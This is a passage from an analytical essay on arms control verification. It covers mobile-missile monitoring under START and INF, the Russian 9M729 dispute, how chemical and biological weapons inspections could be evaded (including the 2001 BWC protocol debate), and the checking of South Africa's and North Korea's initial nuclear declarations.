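Each side could also ask the other, up to seven times a year, to display the launchers at a base it chose. The side that received the request had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and put the launchers where satellites could see them. With so little time, a commander with illegal launchers at the base would have had to drive them away on open roads while the requesting side watched.

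START also capped stored mobile missiles at 250. An American legal analysis, *START I*, notes that the treaty set no such limit on other stored missiles. Spare mobile missiles are easier to put to use than spare silo missiles because they need only a truck rather than a spare silo.

American negotiators had also wanted to monitor a stronger chokepoint, the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors. They asked to monitor the plants' gates and account for every motor. A state can assemble missiles from finished motors in an ordinary-looking hall, but it needs a specialised plant to make the motors, so counting them would have limited secret assembly too. The Soviet Union resisted, and the United States gave way in return for concessions on the American B-1 and B-2 bombers. START therefore allowed permanent monitoring only at final assembly plants for mobile missiles. The chief American negotiator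 told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that this gave less confidence that the other side was not making or assembling missiles at undeclared places.

A cheaper idea was to tag rocket motors as they left the declared factory and read the tags before every flight test. A cheater could then have built missiles at a secret plant but could not have flight-tested them. Experts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would deploy missiles from a factory whose products it had never flown.

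Nitze's argument about decay was weaker under START than under the INF Treaty. Soviet crews could train on legal SS-25s, legal workshops could repair hidden ones, and legal flight tests would show how the type was ageing. But the Soviet Union also had less reason to hide missiles. It could legally store as many silo missiles as it liked, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought stockpiling these for a breakout would be cheaper and easier than cheating. Hiding SS-25s would also have brought only a modest gain. Each carried one warhead, so 100 hidden missiles would have added less than 2 per cent to the 6,000 warheads the treaty allowed. However, 200 hidden missiles with three warheads each would have added 10 per cent.

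In 1992, the director of central intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for stored missiles, but judged that there had been no large programme to hide several hundred or more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, saw little military reason to cheat. The committee complained that the Chiefs would not say how many hidden missiles would be militarily significant. Without that number, nobody could judge whether a monitoring system that might miss 100 missiles was good enough.

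### The 9M729 missile

The best-documented violation of the INF Treaty involved a new type of missile rather than hidden SS-20s. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which the treaty banned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States identified the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017, reported that Russia had deployed several battalions of it, and released more details in late 2018.

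Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed both sides to test sea- and air-launched cruise missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as if testing one of those missiles. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass for a legal one, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. Russia denied the violation and said that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres.

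If the American account is right, every 9M729 was banned, including those Russia flew only a short distance, because the treaty covered every missile of a type capable of the banned range. It also covered every launcher of a type used or tested to launch such a missile.

The planners had anticipated parts of this route. In January 1988, a critic whose article is in the CIA file asked how the West would know a new missile's range if the Soviet Union never tested it at full range. In 1990, the Office of Technology Assessment warned that the range of air-launched cruise missiles would be hard to estimate. But the ranking that Gates sent to the White House covered ballistic missiles and bombers, and it listed the testing of new weapons among the easiest violations to monitor. The Senate committee's full study of how the Soviet Union might cheat on the INF Treaty remained classified and may have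 described this exact route, but the public debate in 1988 was mostly about old missiles in warehouses.

The inspections designed for that danger would have been little help against the 9M729. They ended in 2001, and the inspectors at the Votkinsk gate had checked for ballistic missiles, while the 9M729 was a cruise missile built at another factory. The United States discovered the violation with its own intelligence. Baker counts the detection of such banned missiles as a success for the monitoring system. The public accusation came about three years before the United States confirmed the deployment, so by Nitze's standard there was time to respond. But American protests did not stop Russia from deploying the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

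New START, which came into force in 2011, kept only some of the earlier rules for mobile missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* objected that the treaty dropped permanent factory monitoring and the open displays. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation instead emphasized that the treaty added or kept unique identifiers for all long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 48 hours' notice before a new missile left a Russian factory. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the State Department said that year that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's main limits more than once.

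## Hiding chemical weapons production in commercial industry

A chemical weapons plant may look like a pesticide factory and may make pesticides for most of the year. Most of the equipment and many of the ingredients are legal. Under nuclear safeguards, the existence of an undeclared plant can be enough to show that a state wants a bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) warned that the same inference cannot be drawn from a chemical plant, because many legitimate plants could make poison gas whether or not their owners ever intend to.

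There are also hundreds of times as many chemical plants as nuclear ones, so inspectors cannot watch one gate as they did at the Votkinsk missile factory. The Office thought that if inspectors monitored a single chokepoint, a cheater would simply concentrate its efforts there. It recommended combining declarations, notifications and inspections so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

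### Misusing a declared plant

A state that secretly makes chemical weapons at a declared commercial plant can explain the workers, deliveries and waste as part of the plant's normal business. It also saves time, because converting a suitable plant would take weeks or months, by the Office's estimate.

Chemical residues are the best evidence of weapons production hidden in a commercial plant. *Technical Aspects of Chemical Weapon Proliferation*, a chapter of an Office of Technology Assessment study, reported that production leaves residues for weeks and sometimes years, and that laboratories can detect a few parts per trillion. Cleaning a plant is unlikely to remove every trace. But inspectors must be free to take samples in the right places, and some legal products break down into the same substances as nerve agents do.

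Ventilation and safety equipment are weaker evidence. Extra ventilation may mean that a plant handles something very poisonous, or that it obeys strict environmental laws. A lack of safety equipment does not rule out weapons production. The German government once argued that a plant a German firm had sold to Iraq could not be for weapons because it lacked such equipment, but Saddam Hussein's government was willing to let workers die. Iraqi officials later admitted to about 100 accidents a year involving chemical agents.

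A material balance, which compares what enters a plant with what leaves it, is too imprecise for large plants because inspectors can measure it only to within 2 or 3 per cent. The uncertainty is 200 to 300 tonnes a year for a plant that handles 10,000 tonnes, and 20 to 30 tonnes for one that handles 1,000. Some analysts hoped instead to recognise weapons production from the proportions of ingredients a plant used. The Office replied that these proportions vary with the production method and its efficiency, citing a 1991 study by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, made during the treaty negotiations.

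In *Chemical Weapons Convention Verifiability Assessment*, Mengel, Dee and colleagues (1994) examined the possible violations one by one for the US arms control agency. They took 100 tonnes of agent as the usual measure of a militarily significant quantity. They saw no practical way to detect a declared commercial plant making more weapons ingredients than it reported. They were much more confident about detecting a restart at a declared former weapons plant, because inspectors would know where it was and could monitor it.

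After making the agent, the cheater also has to fill munitions, store them and move them, and each of these steps gives satellites, informants and inspectors another chance to detect the violation.

### Building a plant in secret

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so an undeclared plant avoids them. But the cheater loses its commercial excuse and has to pay for a new building. The Office estimated that a sophisticated nerve-agent plant would cost $30 million to $50 million. Secrecy may also force the builders to buy from several suppliers or use second-hand equipment, which makes accidents more likely.

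Libya's plant at Rabta, about 35 miles from Tripoli, is the best-documented example. The Office based its account on press reports, which it neither confirmed nor challenged. Satellites photographed the construction during the 1980s. Libya called the site a pharmaceutical factory, but it was surrounded by high fences and 40-foot sand walls, and its air filters looked too large for making medicines. About 30 German companies had links to the project, and 1,300 labourers came from Thailand, which meant that many foreigners could describe what was inside.

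In August 1988, toxic waste spilled during a trial run at the plant and killed a pack of wild dogs, whose bodies a satellite detected. When Libyan officials telephoned for advice from the German company that had designed the plant, American intelligence intercepted the call. Two years later, Libya reportedly tried to make the plant look burned down by painting scorch marks on the roofs and burning lorryloads of tyres, but the deception worked for only a few days.

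Rabta was an easy case in some ways. It stood in a desert, in a country that had little chemical industry and depended on foreign workers. The Office expected an industrialised country to be able to hide production inside a large chemical complex, where satellite images would show nothing unusual. Mengel and colleagues likewise thought that intelligence would probably not find a secret plant. If it did, inspectors with enough access and the right to take samples would have a good chance of proving the violation.

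### Keeping a dormant capacity

A patient cheater could wait until a crisis to make any poison gas. Until then, it would keep a plant that it could convert quickly, perhaps with a store of ingredients and empty munitions. This would shorten its breakout, and inspectors would have no gas to find in the meantime.

The signs that remain visible are ambiguous. A large stock of ingredients may be a commercial reserve, and soldiers in gas masks may be training to defend themselves. Mengel and colleagues pointed out that an undeclared stock of ingredients is not necessarily a violation, although the convention's members could judge it one if the owner cannot justify the quantity. Clear evidence may appear only when the plant starts making agent. To meet Nitze's standard of effective verification, the other side would then have to notice the production and respond within weeks or months.

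The convention deals best with plants that have already made weapons. Fourteen states declared 97 of them, and by the end of 2023 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses, according to OPCW (2025), the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention. OPCW inspectors still visit converted plants, including two in Libya in 2024. A factory that has never made weapons gets no special attention, even if it would be just as easy to convert to weapons production.

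### Lists, routine inspections and the odds of selection

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and closely related chemicals with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains ingredients and poisons that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains those it uses in bulk. Member states must also declare many other plants that make organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The ban covers any poison that a state intends to use as a weapon, even if it is not on a schedule.

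Small producers are not routinely inspected. India's National Authority CWC gives inspection thresholds of 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes a year for Schedule 2 chemicals, depending on the chemical, and 200 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 chemicals and for other plants. Mengel and colleagues criticised the convention for setting some limits well above a militarily significant quantity. The limits keep the number of sites to inspect manageable, but they exempt some plants that could be dangerous.

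At a declared plant, inspectors compare the records and equipment with the declaration and may take samples. Managed access applies here too, and governments tried it during practice inspections at chemical plants. Mengel and colleagues judged that routine inspections were adequate for checking declarations but were not designed to catch a determined cheater.

The OPCW's figures for 2024 show how rarely plants are inspected. No site was inspected more than once that year, so dividing inspections by sites gives the average chance of selection. The last column is calculated as if inspections were spread evenly over the year.

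| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Chance in a year | Chance in a three-month season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 10% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 4.6% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% | 1.0% |

In their budget decision, OPCW members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). If the number and mix of sites stay the same, the chances of inspection in 2026 will be about a twentieth higher than those in the table. An average site would have a 4.1 per cent chance of an inspection during the year and about a 1 per cent chance in any three months.

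So a cheater that needs one season at an "other" plant has a more than 99 per cent chance that no inspector will arrive while it is making the agent. If traces last for another year, and the cheater needs that year to fill and store its weapons, inspectors have 15 months in which a visit could catch it, and the chance of a visit rises to about 4 per cent. If the cheater spread the work over five such plants, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one in that time would be about 19 per cent.

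A 4 per cent chance of a visit would rarely deter cheating, even if every visit exposed it. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 units and a concealment cost of 3, a penalty of 20 deterred only if the chance of detection was above 23 per cent. With a 4 per cent chance, the penalty would have to exceed 165. At a Schedule 2 site, the chance of a visit over the same 15 months would be 24 per cent, just enough for a penalty of 20 to deter. But a cheater that can choose will take the less closely monitored route, as Edmunds and Strait showed with missile factories.

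Most visits would probably be less revealing than this. Inspectors took samples in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024, and in none in 2021 or 2022. If sampling were the only way to expose the cheater, and the 2024 rate applied to every type of plant, the 4 per cent chance would fall to about one in 800. This estimate is too pessimistic, because inspectors may also notice odd equipment or false records, and may then ask for samples.

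Innocent mistakes make deliberately false records harder to spot. In 2024, the OPCW compared declarations for 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were large enough for both the exporting and importing countries to have to declare them, and found discrepancies in 567. Inspectors also asked for declarations to include more information after more than half of their industry inspections. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions but very weak evidence of a weapons programme.

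### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

A challenge inspection could reach an undeclared plant, but no member has requested one since the convention came into force in 1997. In 2003, members asked the OPCW to stay prepared for such inspections (OPCW 2025), and it still trains for them.

One likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would help the suspect. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that a site is illegal, and expects managed access to hide the proof of illegal activity from inspectors half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be 54 per cent sure, because 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.30) is 0.54, but the suspect would announce that the inspectors had cleared it. The accuser might also have to reveal how it learned about the site.

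The host could refuse entry. Mengel and colleagues noted that refusal would itself violate the convention, which gives the accuser a violation to cite even if the inspectors never get in. But the United States weakened this argument by passing a law that, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), lets the president block challenge inspections and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The United States would find it awkward to condemn another country for doing the same.

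In Dresher's game, an inspection that had not yet been used still deterred cheating. But after nearly 30 years without a request for a challenge inspection, a real cheater has less reason to expect one. The cheater still cannot rule one out, particularly if a defector gives a rival government precise evidence.

### The Senate debate of 1997

American critics used these weaknesses to argue against joining the convention. Four former defence secretaries, James Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld, Caspar Weinberger and Dick Cheney, called compliance unverifiable and the treaty unenforceable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cohen, Albright Lobby for Chemical Arms Pact*. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* added that states that secretly kept chemical weapons would gain a military advantage over those that gave them up.

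Supporters conceded that small-scale production would be very hard to detect. But one of them argued in the Congressional Record that American intelligence was highly confident of catching a state that tried to turn illegal production into a significant military capability. He quoted Richard Perle, a critic of the treaty, who had testified that possessing lethal chemicals did not by itself give a state that capability. Another supporter said that perfect security against chemical weapons was unattainable and that the Senate should take the greatest improvement it could get.

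Much of the dispute was over how much gas is militarily significant. One condition before the Senate treated a single ton as significant, a hundredth of the amount Mengel and colleagues used. If one ton matters, the critics were right that the convention is largely unverifiable. A cheater that wants 100 tonnes in usable weapons has to do much more work and take many more risks. Even for that amount, the supporters who claimed "high confidence" went further than the independent panel, which saw no reliable way to find an undeclared stockpile.

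The supporters had the better argument about whether to join. American law already required the United States to destroy its chemical weapons, and the opponents supported that destruction in a statement to the Senate. By staying out, the United States would therefore have given up inspection rights and a legal basis for objecting to other countries' production, without keeping a chemical arsenal to deter cheaters. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

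### The routes that known violators took

The best-known cases mostly involve state programmes and undeclared facilities rather than misuse of inspected commercial plants. Iraq and Libya built special plants with foreign help in the 1980s, before the convention existed. Syria joined in 2013 but left parts of its programme out of its declaration. According to SIPRI, OPCW investigations found that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared Syrian bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Western governments also accuse Russia of keeping an undeclared programme, which Russia denies.

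These cases may be misleading about which route is most common. Iraq and Libya had no industry inspections to evade when they built their plants, and Syria drew attention to its hidden weapons by using them. A state that made a small stock of weapons in a declared factory and never used them could still be undiscovered.

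## Why the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In July 2001, after six and a half years of negotiation, the United States rejected a protocol (an addition to the treaty) that would have created an inspectorate. American officials argued that the inspections would be too easy to evade to justify the risk of exposing secrets.

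### What the protocol would have added

Under the convention alone, members exchange information about their laboratories each year, but nobody checks it, and many members send little or nothing. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

In September 1991 the members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to look for ways of checking compliance. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) lists 21 possible measures, from reading scientific publications to taking samples on site. The experts judged the measures only on scientific and technical merit. They thought no single measure could prove compliance, but some combinations would help.

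A second body, called simply the Ad Hoc Group, then had to turn these ideas into treaty language. Its 1994 mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint, told it to consider "possible verification measures" that were reliable, cost-effective and as unintrusive as possible. The group met 24 times between January 1995 and August 2001, according to SIPRI. When it got stuck, its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, wrote a compromise text of 210 pages and released it on 30 March 2001 (Arms Control Association). It had three layers:

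- Declarations: each member would have to report its most relevant sites, such as large biodefence laboratories, which develop protection against biological attack.
- Visits: international staff would visit declared sites chosen at random, and could also visit a site to clear up questions about a declaration.
- Investigations: a member could demand an investigation of a suspicious site, declared or not, or of a suspicious outbreak of disease.

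Random visits would have been rare. According to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*, Tóth's text capped the number of visits for each country and each site. It also exempted many large drug manufacturers at least until the protocol's first review conference, due within five years of its entry into force. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide and calculated that about 90 of them, or 3.6 per cent, would receive a visit each year. The rate for sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2024 was similar, at 3.9 per cent.

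### The American argument

Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced the rejection in Geneva on 25 July 2001. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the text, which makes four main claims:

1. Almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and they changed too often for anyone to keep a complete list.
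2. The declarations would cover an almost random selection of these facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of the declared ones, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness" and said it would deter nobody.
3. Even at a guilty site, a visit would have almost no chance of finding anything useful.
4. Visits would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

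He concluded that the protocol's risks outweighed its benefits and that no redrafting could change this, because its approach was copied from inspections designed for other weapons.

### Could a cheater avoid the visits?

Pearson and his colleagues, three British academics who supported the protocol, replied in August that the declarations would cover the sites of greatest concern and that nobody had intended to list every laboratory. Governments had already counted these sites. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. In 1998 Austria and Britain had told the drug industry that each European Union country would probably declare tens of sites.

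These counts show that governments could have compiled the list and that it would have been far from random, but not that it would have included a site where a government was cheating. A government planning to cheat could read the rules and choose a building they did not cover, which random visits would have no chance of finding. Even if the government cheated at a declared site, the chance of a visit there in five years would be only about 17 per cent.

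The defenders' best reply is that moving to an undeclared site has drawbacks for the cheater, as it does with chemical weapons. The cheater could no longer pass the work off as innocent and would risk an informant prompting an investigation. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an editorial in a bulletin on chemical and biological weapons, similarly described the protocol's aim as making any government considering a violation less certain that it could keep the work hidden.

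How much this would deter cheating depends on how costly an undeclared site is, and the evidence supports Mahley's view. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including one to build a germ factory from commercially available materials. If such materials are enough, a cheater can set up an undeclared site at relatively little cost.

Mahley was less convincing when he contrasted biology with chemistry. He said that an undeclared chemical plant with the right features would itself arouse suspicion, but the Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1993 that such plants often have innocent uses. The United States joined the chemical convention anyway. A better reason for treating the two differently is that the chemical convention also covered weapons that states had admitted to owning. By August 2001 its inspectors had completed about 1,000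 inspections, 649 of which concerned chemical weapons, including their storage and destruction. No member of the biological convention had declared a stockpile, so biological inspectors would have had no comparable work.

Most visits would have gone to innocent countries. Pearson and his colleagues said that no multilateral treaty could single out suspects, which explains why the negotiators spread the visits widely. But visiting a Danish vaccine plant would still not help inspectors find a weapon elsewhere.

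### What the Soviet programme showed

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Ekaterinburg, killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

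British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They left convinced that they had seen parts of a weapons programme, although their hosts denied it. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992 and agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits, starting with civilian sites. Several visits took place in 1993 and 1994, but the three countries never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and the arrangement lapsed.

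This history supports Mahley in two ways. A huge programme stayed hidden behind legitimate work for more than 15 years, and when visits began, Russia kept the most important sites closed even though it had promised access at the highest political level. A protocol with more safeguards for the host probably would not have opened them.

The protocol's defenders can answer that the Soviet programme grew under a treaty with no declarations or visits. The 1991 visits also had some success, since seeing the sites strengthened the experts' suspicions. In 2001 the bulletin's editors asked how the United States would now resolve its questions about the former Soviet military facilities at Ekaterinburg, Kirov and Sergiyev Posad. Under the protocol, the United States could at least have demanded an investigation, and a refusal would have been some evidence of a violation.

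The Soviet case therefore supports investigations more than random visits. The experts in 1991 knew where to go and what to look for because a defector had told them, whereas a team sent at random to check a declaration would have known neither.

### Would visits have exposed secrets?

Mahley said that a drug company's secrets include facts that look harmless, such as the layout of its equipment and its total capacity, which reveals the size of its market. Managed access would not fully protect these secrets, because visitors might infer what the company had covered up. A company that covered a lot might also look guilty, and a commercial rival could exploit the suspicion.

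Pearson replied in the same bulletin that the United States would receive at most seven visits a year, a tiny fraction of the inspections regulators already carried out. The protocol also protected trade secrets more strongly than the chemical convention, under which American companies already accepted inspections. Some American officials had misunderstood the text. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said it would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors into American drug companies, but inspectors would have worked for an international organisation, and a host could have refused those of a particular nationality. The commercial danger looks small, given so few visits and so many exemptions.

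The biodefence objection was stronger. Officials told *The New York Times* that the need to hide projects such as the germ factory was a significant reason for the rejection. Pearson and his colleagues pointed to an article of the protocol that guaranteed each member's right to work on protection against biological weapons, but that right did not include keeping the work secret. The protocol's defenders thought the secrecy itself was dangerous, because a project that might reassure other governments if it were declared could alarm them if a newspaper exposed it.

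Each concession to secrecy also made the protocol less likely to detect cheating. According to Pearson and his colleagues, the United States had persuaded the negotiators to require declarations of fewer biodefence and production sites, then complained that the declarations were incomplete. This was inconsistent, but it does not refute Mahley's claim that no version of the protocol could both protect American secrets and detect cheating.

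### The standard decides the verdict

The two sides often judged the protocol by different standards. It clearly fails Nitze's standard of "effective" verification, because nobody could rely on it to expose a hidden programme in time to respond. A State Department official went further, saying it "added nothing to our verification capabilities" (USINFO (2001)). That is true if verification means being able to certify that a country is complying, but false if it includes new information and a right to investigate.

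Pearson and his colleagues compared the protocol with having the convention alone, and argued that the mandate required the group only to strengthen the convention, not to uncover illegal work. The protocol easily meets that standard. But the Americans' stricter test had a precedent in 1999, when NATO leaders, including the American president, called for a protocol with "effective verification measures".

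The earlier deterrence calculation shows why both assessments can be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protocol raised the chance of exposing a secret programme from 10 to 25 per cent. A 25 per cent chance would be just enough to deter the cheater who stands to make a modest gain and faces a heavy penalty, but far too low to deter the one who stands to make a huge gain and faces a light penalty.

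Mahley's premises therefore establish only that random visits would have verified very little, which is less than he concluded. They leave open whether investigations had value and whether the loss of secrets would have outweighed a small gain in deterrence. Mahley had defended American policy before a House subcommittee two weeks earlier (Mahley, 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). James Leonard, another witness at that hearing, said the protocol had clear flaws but completing it would still make the country safer.

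### From the collapse to the talks of 2026

More than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating countries had just spoken in favour of Tóth's text, but the talks collapsed within weeks of the American speech. They might have stalled anyway, because some delegations wanted members to abandon separate export controls on biological technology once the protocol took effect, and the United States refused. Pearson urged the other countries to adopt the text without the Americans, but they did not.

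Formal work resumed only after a conference in 2022 set up a working group to strengthen the convention. On 23 September 2025, President Trump surprised the group by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the opportunity instead of analysing the details.

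The idea came with few details to analyse. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a disarmament blog, reports that the United States gave the working group no paper explaining it. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and investigate outbreaks. He mentioned verification at the end of his speech, without connecting it to AI.

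AI could weaken Mahley's claim that there are too many laboratories to track, since software can compare far more publications and purchase records than a small staff can. But AI cannot give anyone a right of entry, and the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that it cannot create a verification system that members have not agreed to. If a program screened 10,000 innocent laboratories and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, somebody would have to clear those 100 without the visits that the 2001 protocol would have provided for such questions.

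The working group's draft report proposes another group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. In August 2026 the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The working group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have also objected to the draft. By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text (CBW Events 2026), but any of them could reopen it if the whole report failed. They still disagreed about transfers of biological technology, which had divided the negotiators in 2001 (NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish a report for the convention's review conference in 2027.

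## Checking that a first declaration is complete

Inspectors under the biological protocol would have had no declared weapons to count. Most other arms agreements begin with an initial declaration, in which each party lists everything it holds that the agreement covers, and later inspections look for changes from that list. If a state leaves 50 kilograms of plutonium out of its declaration, even perfect monitoring of what it declared will not find the missing material. The dispute over the Soviet SS-20 missiles had the same cause, because inspectors at the factory gate could not count missiles that had left before inspections began.

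A declaration is correct if everything on it exists as stated, and complete if the state has nothing else to declare. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, former IAEA inspectors recall debating whether correctness implied completeness and deciding that it did not.

Inspectors can check correctness by going to the listed places and measuring what is there. Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors learn little about one building by finding another empty. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has a secret store, which could be in any of 1,000 buildings. If they search 300 and find nothing, the chance is still 41 per cent. Finding a single hidden bomb would have proved the declaration incomplete. Inspectors therefore also calculate how much the state could have made and compare the result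 with what it declared.

### The material balance and its error

That calculation is a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

To check an initial declaration, inspectors start the material balance before production began, when the stock was zero. If measurements were perfect, any material unaccounted for would have been lost or hidden. But as with chemical plants, measurement errors grow with the quantity of material, while the amount needed for one bomb stays the same.

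Bomb-makers want uranium-235, an isotope (a form of the element with a particular weight) that makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. An imaginary enrichment plant takes in natural uranium and produces a little highly enriched uranium and a lot of depleted uranium, which still contains some uranium-235. Together, the two products must contain all the uranium-235 that went in.

| | Uranium-235 |
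|---|---|
| Fed in: 400 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.71% | 2,840 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium: 1 tonne at 90% | −900 kg |
| Depleted uranium: 399 tonnes at 0.48% | −1,915 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 25 kg |

The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the gap could be enough material for a bomb. It could also come from an error in measuring the depleted uranium. If the true concentration of uranium-235 there was 0.486 per cent instead of 0.48, almost nothing is missing.

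An error of 0.01 percentage points in the depleted uranium would give the balance a standard error of 40 kilograms. To accuse an honest state no more than 5 per cent of the time, inspectors would then have to ignore any gap below about 66 kilograms. They would have only a 15 per cent chance of noticing if a state hid 25 kilograms, and would reach a 95 per cent chance only if it hid about 132 kilograms, enough for five bombs. At a plant a tenth of the size with the same percentage errors, they would almost certainly notice 25 kilograms missing.

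### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and submitted its initial declaration on 30 October. The declaration included uranium from six atomic bombs that the country had secretly built and then melted down, but it did not mention the bombs. South Africa had returned the last of this uranium to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September, ten days before the safeguards agreement came into force.

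The IAEA's members asked it to verify that the declaration was complete. Its team concentrated on the pilot enrichment plant, which had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989. The rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but many of the plant's records went back to the mid-1970s. The team compared the registers of uranium entering and leaving the plant with its running times and electricity use. The inspectors in the PNNL interviews remember reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. To check for forgery, the team also had laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, date samples of the records.

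In September 1992, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* reported the first results, which included apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances of the pilot plant and a larger one. It suggested that poor accounting might explain them. The pilot plant's operators had measured the enriched uranium by the standards of the time, but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the depleted uranium, which was worth little. The team found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

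The team had also visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. It saw a metal building on a concrete floor and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests and then abandoned the site.

President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's weapons programme on 24 March 1993. One inspector later said that the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself, because the country had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain. The reasoning is sound, but the 1992 report mentioned no sign of a weapons programme.

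The team then examined many thousands of records and technical reports, which described chemical losses specific to the plant. By September 1993, the remaining discrepancy at the pilot plant was within the normal uncertainty. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

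Accounts differ on why the numbers came to agree. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, attributes the match to counting weapons uranium that South Africa had not previously reported. The IAEA's report instead credits closer study of the records, and the agency's audit found that all the weapons uranium was already under safeguards when the agreement came into force. The documents better support the IAEA's account, in which South Africa declared its highly enriched uranium from the start and concealed only how it had used the material.

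The reconstruction left some gaps. De Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents a week before his announcement. Logbooks for the individual bombs survived, and inspectors matched the serial numbers in them to the remaining components. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme had used, and the larger plant's balance was still unresolved in September 1993. According to Heinonen, the IAEA's 2010 statement was the first to list South Africa among the states with no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

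### North Korea's plutonium

In its initial declaration, submitted on 4 May 1992, North Korea reported a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel. Operators extract it by dissolving the fuel and separating the plutonium chemically, which leaves radioactive liquid waste.

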